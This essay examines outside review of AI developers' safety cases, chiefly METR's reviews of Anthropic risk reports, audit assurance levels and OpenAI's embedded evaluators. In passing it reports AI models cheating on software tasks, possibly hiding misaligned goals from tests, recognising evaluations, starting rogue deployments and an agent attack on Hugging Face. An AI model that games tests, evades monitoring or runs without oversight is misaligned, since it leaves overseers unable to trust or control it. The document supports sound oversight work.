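Reviewers can ask a developer questions only if the developer is willing to answer. DeepMind's reviewers worked from public documents, as does anyone who reads only the published version of a safety case.

Suppose the manufacturer of the hospital's linen cart publishes its safety case with one passage about the sensor blacked out. A porter who reads it can still check the reasoning, and can see that a passage is missing but not what it says. The porter also can't find out whether the engineers recorded all their runs or only the 300 good ones, whether the hospital will get the software they tested, or whether anyone at the company disagreed with the conclusion, and nothing on the page shows that this information is missing.

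METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, has tried to close such gaps in risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic made the argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which it says it wrote as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy.

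### Documents, answers and interviews

Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's draft review of it, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. A reviewer can use the unredacted text to see what the developer removed, and the sample data to check whether a summary matches the results. Anthropic's staff had compiled the threshold evidence for an earlier decision, so they could not have shaped it to please METR, although the company still chose which documents to hand over.

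METR asked Anthropic for more detail on five points, including how the company checked the accuracy of its monitors, how much more computing power had gone into the newer models, and whether any employee had reported a breach of the safety policy. METR had to take some answers on trust, such as the estimates of computing power, which it could not directly verify.

Interviews let reviewers check written answers against the knowledge of people who didn't write them. METR asked to speak to employees who had not seen their employer's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

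One interview is a weak check. If one in ten employees with relevant knowledge knew that an answer was false and would say so, interviewing one of them at random would uncover it 10% of the time. Ten interviews would uncover it about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Volunteers are not a random sample, and an employee with something damaging to report may be the least likely to volunteer.

### The assurance checklist

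Near the start of its review, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR expected its own judgement to depend on. Anthropic had to answer whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. The assumptions included the following:

- Nobody had trained the model to hide or silently lose abilities that count towards the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy.
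- METR knew of every unusual feature that would substantially change the model's dangerous abilities.
- The written reasoning that METR saw was the model's own, without summaries or alterations, and Anthropic had not trained it to look harmless.
- Nobody had seen the model do badly on purpose at any point in training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught this.
- Anthropic had withheld nothing else that researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities.

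With a checklist like this, leaving out evidence means making a false statement. If the cart's manufacturer leaves failed runs out of its safety case, it can say later that it never promised a full record, unless it has confirmed in writing that the record is complete. In that case, it has either lied or made a mistake that somebody can trace. METR also asked Anthropic to let Anthropic's employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

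The checklist led to at least one correction. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Developers read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and training pressure can make it less revealing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer was not necessarily dishonest, because the people who filled in the checklist may not have known what the investigation later found.

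Readers of the review learn much less than METR did. Anthropic's answers remain private, and METR could not disclose which assumptions the company had confirmed. But the questions are public, and outsiders can ask other developers to answer them publicly. METR had already used a similar checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.

### Four tests of a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove. METR applied four tests.

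| Test | Question for the reviewer | METR's finding in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information did the developer remove, and how much? | Fairly small passages on training methods, data filtering, differences between models and internal research |
| Justification | Are the publicly stated reasons sound? | Yes. The passages could help competitors or people who want to misuse the models. |
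| Balance | Does the redaction weigh the developer's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in openness? | Yes. Publishing the passages would have brought little benefit or done harm. |
| Materiality | Does a removed passage matter to the reviewer's disagreements with the case? | Details of the growth in computing power and of the changes between Opus 4 and 4.1 mattered to METR's assessment. The other redactions did not. |

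After the last finding, METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing details. The final public version at least describes the kind of information METR had received, and METR thought withholding the rest was right.

These findings help even readers who will never see the redacted passages. If a developer could cut text without marking the place, any sentence in the report might be missing an important qualification, and a cautious reader would have to distrust them all. Marking the cuts limits this doubt to a few places. But only someone who has compared both versions can confirm that every cut is marked, which is why METR thought it valuable to confirm that Anthropic had done this. A statement that the marked passages are immaterial reduces the doubt about those places too.

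How much a reader learns from a reviewer's statement that redactions are immaterial depends on the reviewer. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the redactions hide nothing important. If the reader is right, the reviewer will call them immaterial 95% of the time. If not, the reviewer will still do so 10% of the time. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of 95/10 = 9.5, which raises the reader's confidence from 80% to about 97%. If a careless or timid reviewer would call important redactions immaterial half the time, the ratio is only 95/50 = 1.9 and the reader's confidence rises to about 88%.

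### Two reviews of sabotage risk

In the 2025 report, Anthropic considered nine pathways by which sabotage could make a later catastrophe more likely, including hidden flaws in code, poisoned training data for future models, and interference with major governments' decisions. METR judged the main claims by whether Anthropic had supplied adequate information, whether its reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed. It agreed with Anthropic about all nine pathways and the overall conclusion.

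METR also graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant issue makes a claim meaningfully less certain without overturning the conclusion, and a critical issue probably would overturn it. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor. Neither version lists a critical issue.

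Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime, so part of the fall reflects real improvement. But some of the published issues are new, so a reader can't tell from the totals how many of the original objections Anthropic answered. One significant remaining issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR pointed out that this difficulty probably depends on the company's own precautions. METR's main disagreement was about simple, "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be reasoning this way without Anthropic's tests making it obvious, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

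Private comments before publication improve a report but can hide how weak it was at first. In 2026 METR addressed this by publishing two reviews of Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version Anthropic shared on February 11, and a second review with the same title (2026) covers the March 3 revision. When it published the reviews, METR (2026) advised readers to use the first because it is an assessment of the report as METR originally received it.

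The new report had eight pathways and five redactions. Anthropic said four protected intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic made the fifth for public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR accepted all five on balance, but noted that Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little harm. Readers of the public version could not have made these small corrections.

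METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. Some of the answers led METR to withdraw or downgrade objections, and it labelled the withdrawn ones "resolved by private correspondence". For example, Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, and METR wanted to know why. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained privately, but readers don't know what the explanation was.

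Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious side tasks when told to. In another private answer, it told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

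METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it was "uncertain" about one of the four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment tests. The model might have recognised the tests. It had also misbehaved elsewhere, for instance by cheating in more than 10% of runs on one of METR's sets of software tasks, and METR thought Anthropic might have missed similar behaviour. The March revision fixed two significant and six minor issues, but METR remained uncertain about this claim.

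METR could accept the conclusion without accepting every claim because it had other reasons to believe it. It agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6's limited ability to carry out complex long-term plans, together with monitoring, made ambitious harm very difficult. The public had also been using the model for weeks without a major incident, and METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident without that record.

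### Accepting a conclusion and rejecting the case

METR's next review relied even more on such outside reasons. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with this conclusion but finds the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

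Anthropic began by arguing that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers and therefore could not automate AI research. It treated the ability to automate AI research as an early sign that a model could automate other research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

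At first, eleven employees thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic went back to the five who thought it likely or already possible, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

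The answers Anthropic got were not very informative, because the most reassuring option was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who choose it could think the chance is 2% or 40%, and neither estimate would by itself justify calling a catastrophe very unlikely. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

The survey also encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read in its introduction that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no reason to think that the follow-up conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had received only summaries of them. METR also doubted, based on its own experiments on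 programmers' productivity, that people accurately judge how AI affects their work.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could dangerously speed up research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would become automated before other dangerous fields, such as biological weapons research.

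In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because its own tests had found the model incapable of such research and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating an important field.

A reviewer can believe a safety case's conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. METR's confidence that the risk is very low came from other evidence, and Anthropic's survey added little. A reader who learns only that METR "agrees" would overestimate how much the case supports that conclusion. A review should therefore judge the conclusion and the argument separately, as METR's did.

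For a decision made in May, Anthropic's defenders could fairly reply that a decision-maker cares about the danger, not the quality of the report, and that the danger was low. But months of public use could not have justified the original release, because they came afterwards, and a new model has no such record. Neither Anthropic's argument nor METR's agreement covered Claude Mythos Preview, which is more capable than Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had relied on the same survey for a model that could replace its researchers, the survey might not have revealed the danger.

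METR found these faults using only the questionnaire, a description of the follow-up and a truthful answer about one respondent. Its four redaction tests would not have exposed them, because Anthropic had not redacted anything from this part of the report. The company had summarised internal evidence without including it, and METR did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate. A reviewer who checks only the redactions can therefore overlook the most important missing evidence.

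### An assessment of four companies

A reviewer of a risk report is limited to the dangers and evidence the developer chose. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned a different kind of assessment, in which it would periodically judge the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole rather than model by model. The first result was its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

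Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources to write its own argument about whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without human knowledge or permission.

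METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Because METR chose the question, it could consider the whole industry, including internal models that no public safety case covered. But unlike METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, this assessment doesn't identify which step of any developer's own argument is wrong.

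Anthropic could veto METR's 2026 reviews of its reports, although METR writes that this control was mainly meant for removing sensitive information. The four companies had no right to approve the public Frontier Risk Report and could decide only which of their private information METR could disclose.

However, any of the companies could have left the project silently before giving that approval. This may matter more than the veto. METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing Anthropic's reports, so if Anthropic had blocked a review, outsiders could have asked about it. But if a fifth company had joined the Frontier Risk Report and left when the findings looked bad, outsiders would not know.

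Readers also can't see where the companies removed information, except where METR noted it. METR stated that the unmarked redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions. It acknowledged that the companies had removed interesting supporting details, and that it had itself left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. The report is therefore good evidence about the industry in early 2026, but a poor basis for deciding which company to trust.

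### Levels of assurance

Two reviewers may report that they "found no serious problems" even though one spent three weeks sending questions to a model and the other spent a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such reviews apart. A level describes how confident the auditors are in their findings, not how safe the company is, so auditors could reach the third level and report with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

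| Level | Typical access | What auditors may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of a system, with and without its filters, and receive some internal documents and written statements. | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more. Auditors see part of the system's internal workings, unredacted safety cases, samples of training logs, and records of decisions and incidents. They interview staff in several departments. | Problems outside the samples, long-running or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
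| AAL-3, high | Several years. Auditors have full access to all models and training data, monitor the company continuously, and may examine any process or decision. | Very sophisticated deception, such as collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several teams use tamper-evident records and inspect hardware and sites at short notice. | Entirely new forms of deception, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

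At the lower two levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can find mistakes and sloppy work but largely assume that the company is honest. At AAL-1, they might report that they found no sign of an ability during three weeks of testing. At AAL-2, they could report that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Auditors can rule out deliberate deception only at the upper levels. Brundage and colleagues imagine the United States and China using AAL-4 audits to verify an agreement on AI safety.

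More access also reduces what Brundage and colleagues call "abstraction errors", in which auditors are right about the part they examined but wrong about the whole. For example, a company's public chatbot may have excellent safeguards while its engineers use a version with wider permissions and fewer filters, or the company may change a filter the week after the audit. Auditors who see only one system can't rule out either possibility, so they should say that their findings apply only to that system.

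Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report among the first AAL-1 audits. Three METR employees are among the paper's many authors, but the rating is modest and plausible. METR saw more internal material than AAL-1 requires, but it accepted many answers without checking them and interviewed only one employee.

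The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report gave METR access across their whole organisations, which is closer to AAL-2. But the assessment covered a single month, and letting companies leave silently is hard to reconcile with an audit at any level.

A high level wouldn't guarantee a good review, because the levels measure access, time and method, and auditors with all three could still accept a bad argument, such as one that relies on a survey whose lowest answer is "below 50%". Nobody has measured how many more errors auditors find at AAL-2 than at AAL-1, and Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. For now, the levels are most useful as labels, since a reader who sees "AAL-1" on a favourable review knows that the auditors could not have ruled out concealment.

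### Secrecy, security and cost

Some of the evidence reviewers need would be dangerous to publish. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged specific weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents but described them only in the unredacted version of its report, to keep the details out of search engines and future models' training data. The post calls this reasonable but still a notable gap in transparency.

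Such a redaction is easy to justify, but it is probably material, because readers need to know how serious the weaknesses are before they can rely on the monitoring. An outside reviewer would help most in cases like this. Yet TheZvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

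Commercial secrecy deserves more suspicion, because a developer benefits from hiding embarrassing facts as well as valuable ones. The secrets can be real, though, and if companies share an auditor, what its staff learn at one may influence their work at another. Privacy and export laws may also limit what a company can show outsiders. And each person with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is another possible target for thieves.

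Reviews take time and cost money. METR began its first review of Anthropic on August 20, 2025 and published it on October 28, and a developer that releases a new model every few months may have released another by then. A company that paid for an AAL-1 audit of each of ten releases a year would spend $3–6 million, about what Brundage and colleagues expect a year of continuous auditing at the higher levels to cost. Once auditors know how to audit an organisation continuously, doing so may make more sense for such a company than starting afresh with every model.

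Most objections about secrecy and security are reasons not to show the evidence to *everyone*. Controlled disclosure addresses them by giving different readers different amounts of detail. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board, senior executives and sometimes regulators receive the full audit report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the public could get a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair.

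Auditors can also examine evidence without taking it away. They might work in the company's offices or on computers that the company monitors, or divide the material so that no single auditor sees everything. In company mergers, "clean teams" study a rival's confidential information but take no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. For tests on a model, Brundage and colleagues want secure computing environments where the auditor can't copy the model and the developer can't watch the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an arrangement, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

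Under controlled disclosure, a reviewer sees the evidence but the public does not, so people have to trust the reviewer instead of the developer. This is an improvement only if the reviewer has less reason than the developer to mislead them and enough skill to notice what is missing.

The arrangement also needs a rule for refusals, because a developer can call anything too sensitive to show. Brundage and colleagues want independent arbitrators to settle disputes about access. If a company refuses without adequate justification, they want the auditor to draw an "adverse inference", which means counting the refusal against the company, as can happen in financial auditing. For example, if the cart's manufacturer will not show anyone the record of its failed runs, a reviewer should not assume there were none. A developer with a good reason for refusing could still let the reviewer check the claim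 another way, such as by inspecting the record on the developer's premises. But the public learns of an adverse inference only if the reviewer is free to report the refusal.

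## Independence and competence of the third party

A flaw is disclosed only if the reviewer both finds and reports it, which takes competence as well as independence. Suppose the manufacturer of the hospital's linen cart hires someone to study its private record of failed runs. An expert who used to work for the manufacturer might find 80% of the serious flaws but report only half of those, so 40% are disclosed. A more independent reviewer who knows little about sensors might report every flaw they find but find only 30%, so fewer are disclosed.

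### The parts of independence

A reviewer can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. The cart's reviewer could lack independence in five ways.

| Part of independence | How the cart's reviewer could lack it | Likely effect on the review |
|---|---|---|
| No share in the design | The reviewer chose the sensor. | The reviewer repeats the original mistake or defends it. |
| No line of command | The reviewer's boss has promised to deliver the cart by March. | The reviewer plays down anything that would delay delivery. |
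| No dependence on the developer's money | Half the reviewer's income comes from the manufacturer. | The reviewer avoids upsetting a valuable client. |
| Freedom to choose questions | The contract covers only braking. | Nobody asks whether the rear of the cart swings out on corners. |
| Freedom to publish | The manufacturer can delete any sentence from the report. | The hospital reads only the favourable findings. |

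*Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments* (Froome, 2005) gives an informal test that covers most of what independence requires. Reviewers should be sheltered from pressure to change their opinion, and a searching assessment should help their careers rather than damage them. The career condition is demanding, because a reviewer who writes critical reports fails the test if developers stop hiring them, even if nobody ever asked them to change a finding.

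IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, defines three degrees of independence. An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work under review. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation has separate management and resources. The required degree depends on the system's safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4, with higher levels requiring a lower failure rate for the safety function.

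| Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Person |
| SIL 2 | Person, or department if the design is novel or complex or the developer has little experience of it |
| SIL 3 | Department, or organisation under the same conditions |
| SIL 4 | Organisation |

These degrees of independence mainly concern separation from the design and the line of command. A separate company doesn't take orders from the developer's managers, but it may still depend on the developer's fees, and a contract may restrict what it can ask.

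Requiring independence can make it harder to find a competent reviewer, because the people who know most about a product often work for its maker or for a competitor. Froome accepts that a company may refuse an assessor from a commercial rival, since a confidentiality agreement can't make the assessor forget what they have learned. The company and its customer then have to agree on someone else, who may know less about the field. AI developers similarly fear that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

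### An adviser without a veto

Peter Froome, a safety consultant, helped to create the role of Independent Safety Auditor in British defence. The Ministry of Defence first required such an auditor in a 1991 interim standard written mainly by Froome and Robin Bloomfield, who later co-invented Assurance 2.0. They drew on their experience in the health and safety department of the Central Electricity Generating Board during the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. That department was independent of the board's operations staff up to director level, and it also dealt with the nuclear regulator. Defence had no statutory regulator, so the new auditor was also meant to do some of a regulator's work.

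As Froome described the role in 2005, the auditor gives an opinion on the safety case but does not have a regulator's power. The leader of the ministry's project team, who is responsible for safety, may overrule that opinion. An auditor who has serious concerns has the right and the duty to raise them, even if they fall outside the agreed scope, and should take unresolved ones to the safety authorities.

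An adviser who cannot stop a project has less reason to bargain over its terms, and the project's leader can't shift responsibility onto the adviser. But the adviser's duty to go to the safety authorities is essential, because without it the leader could easily ignore every objection in private.

The title "auditor" has caused confusion from the start. The draft standard used "assessor", and a committee changed it to "auditor" late in the drafting. Auditing usually means checking whether people did what they planned. Froome thinks this is insufficient because safety is a property of the equipment, not of the process that produced it. A contractor therefore shouldn't withhold failure data on the ground that analysing it isn't an auditor's job. Auditors may also do their own analyses, such as modelling the software's reliability.

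Reviewers must not write any of the safety case, because they would then be judging their own work. If the cart's reviewer finds the section on the sensor unsatisfactory, the manufacturer may ask the reviewer, who evidently knows what it should contain, to fix it. Froome allows the auditor to explain what is wrong and to point to published guidance or a similar project, but the manufacturer has to write the new section.

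The project team usually hires and pays the auditor, which also creates tension. Auditors may hesitate to pursue a problem if the team seems to resent their work, and the team may keep a useless auditor because dismissing one looks like interference. Froome suggests that the team judge auditors by how much of the safety argument they have examined, which anyone can check regardless of whether the team liked the findings.

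### How an assessor plans a review

The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), from a group of British engineering bodies, explains how assessors can decide what to examine before they know where the problems are. Assessors first have to show that they are competent to judge the system, the setting in which people will use it, and the kinds of argument and evidence the case is likely to contain. If they have gaps in their expertise, their assessment plan should name the specialists who will fill them.

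Froome adds that, besides technical knowledge, assessors need auditing skills and the temperament to defend an unpopular position firmly without starting a quarrel. Few people have all three, so he prefers teams for most projects. In 2005 he knew of no fully satisfactory scheme for outsiders to certify an assessor's competence.

According to the ISA Working Group, how rigorous an assessment should be depends on how likely the safety case is to contain serious errors and on the worst harm the system could do. Assessors should not base it on the level of risk that the developer claims. If the developer wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is very safe, an assessor who trusts that conclusion will choose a light review and probably miss the error. An AI model should therefore not get a quick review just because its developer reports a very low risk.

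Some signs of likely error are obvious, such as new technology, a complicated argument or a history of weak safety cases from the same authors. Developers who have never built a similar system may make mistakes because it is unfamiliar, but those who have built many may become complacent.

Rigour has two dimensions. Coverage is how many strands of the argument the assessor examines, and depth is how far the assessor follows each one, from the claim to the supporting report and perhaps to the raw data. Both can vary within one case. The cart's assessor might trace the braking claim to the sensor logs but read only the summary on pinched fingers. If those logs turn out to be weak evidence, the assessor has to change the plan and look harder at whatever else supports the braking claim.

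The plan also needs a timetable, because a developer who delivers the safety case a week before launch leaves no time to act on the assessors' findings. The working group wants firm dates for receiving documents, early informal warnings about possible problems, and a way to raise serious concerns with more senior people. It says the client may comment on a draft report but may not veto it or require changes. Assessors should judge the final version of the safety case, whatever they thought of the drafts, and support their conclusions with argument and evidence.

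### The Nimrod adviser who did not read the reports

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded before the crew could land, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review concluded that escaped fuel had most probably caught fire on a very hot air duct. This danger had been part of the aircraft's design for many years.

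Three organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, analysed the hazards, and the defence ministry's project team completed the case. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the danger of a fire at the duct, so nobody had finished working out how serious many of the hazards were or whether they were under control. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the analysis.

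QinetiQ and the project team could have discovered the truth about the Nimrod safety case by reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The company had never clarified its role, and it sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting. The project team didn't read the reports carefully either, and later classified the fire hazard as "tolerable". According to Haddon-Cave, those involved generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years.

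QinetiQ looked independent by the usual tests, because it had not designed the aircraft and took no orders from BAE. But its customer, the project team, paid it and wanted the safety case finished, and the ministry still owned part of the company. These ties may have made its staff less willing to delay the project, but they don't explain why nobody read the reports. Even a civil servant in the project team's own office, with no independence, would have noticed the open hazards by reading the list.

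The main failure in the Nimrod case was in competence, including the basic skills of planning and carrying out a review. Giving QinetiQ a veto would have made no difference, because it approved the work. Froome's method of judging auditors, published while the Nimrod case was being finished, might have helped. If anyone had asked QinetiQ which parts of the argument it had examined, an honest answer would have been alarming. Separately, the project team had a conflict of interest, because it was both completing the safety case and deciding whether to accept it.

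### Auditing the method or the conclusion

Makers of driverless cars also have outsiders check how they produce safety cases. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case and an independent assessment of it. The assessor may work for the developer if they are sufficiently independent of the people who built the product, so a company can meet the standard without an outsider reading its safety case.

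*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes Waymo's method for making the safety case for its driverless taxis. The top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, and the method includes a procedure for assessing how credible the case is. An auditor could confirm that this procedure is sensible and that Waymo's staff follow it, but still have no opinion on whether the taxis are safe enough for a particular city. To judge that, the auditor would have to examine the crash data, the simulations and the reasons for choosing a given level of risk.

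An audit of the safety case process is still useful, since a company with a poor process will probably miss hazards. But readers can easily misread a press release that says "independent auditors have approved our safety case process" as saying that the auditors approved the safety case itself. The hospital's manager should ask the seller which one the auditors approved.

### Vetoes inside OpenAI

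AI developers have started to write rules for who reviews their safety cases, beginning with their own managers. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Under the guidelines, several senior managers should review the safety case for a training run, and each should be able to veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The reviewers would include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

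Separate vetoes could be a strong check. If each of three reviewers would wrongly approve a bad safety case 30% of the time, and they judged independently, all three would approve it only

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

of the time. But these managers work for one company, face the same competitors and may rely on the same summary of the evidence. If they tend to make the same mistake, the figure could be close to 30%. The research manager is also responsible for the run, and so belongs to the line of command that the review is supposed to check.

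OpenAI wants to hold the managers in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, partly through their performance reviews. This would give them a reason to care about safety, but it may also give them a reason to describe an incident as minor. Another proposal is to pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it within a set time, which doesn't rely on anyone's independence.

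The guidelines also provide for audits and for dissents, which TheZvi labels "pre-mortems". In a pre-mortem, people imagine before a project starts that it has failed, and explain why. A dissent of this kind has much the same purpose as a counter-case, except that its author has to keep working with the people whose plan it criticizes. TheZvi would like more people to have a veto, including the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management.

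The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts of what AI agents do in tamper-proof form, for instance in storage that allows each record to be written only once. An outside auditor who arrives after an incident could then be more confident that nobody had edited the transcripts.

The guidelines don't cover internal use or public release, and OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". In its November account of how it manages risk at all stages, OpenAI is less definite about who reviews what, writing only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group.

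### Outside assessors on OpenAI's premises

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. OpenAI tried a version of this from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitors its AI agents. The researchers had access to code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the OpenAI laptops they used stayed in the building. They found several weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed, though the researchers had not verified this.

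OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got a broad summary. CNA reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that the evaluators, unlike in some earlier work, could not independently disclose where it had made redactions. The evaluators had agreed to these terms but said they expected more transparency in future.

METR and Redwood also investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The three investigators spent six days on site over three visits. There was so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, and they acknowledged that these agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and that he had no good way to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work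 together.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites these admissions as evidence that the study was incomplete. They are also a sign of honesty, and without them outsiders would have struggled to judge how thorough the study was. The limits Greenblatt described are mostly limits of competence, and they affect the whole field. The investigators would not have learned how to follow a large group of agents by being more independent, though more days on site might have helped.

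In its report on the incident, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI had requested redactions and given other feedback, and that the investigators had made corrections and changed the emphasis and tone in places as a result. The British guidance for assessors allows a client to comment in this way, provided that it can't insist on changes. METR also said that it had not seen OpenAI's own report before publication and had not been asked to confirm the claims in it. The two reports therefore don't necessarily confirm each other on every point.

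### What the November agreements allow

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in response to a similar pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal between evaluators.

| Assessor | Scope | Limits on access | What the assessor may publish |
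|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four claims about whether models undermine their safeguards | A team of six for four months. Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact evidence |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR sets its own priorities within that run. | Access, resources and safety arrangements agreed with OpenAI | Findings, after redaction of confidential information |
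| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks. Selected models, documents and researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | "Deep access", which the company has not defined | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

None of these organisations designed OpenAI's models or reports to its managers, so they would do well on those two criteria under IEC 61508. They are much less free to choose their questions. METR has the most freedom, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the work is narrower than the broad survey METR proposed. OpenAI has allowed more freedom in some earlier tests of unreleased models. *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular capability.

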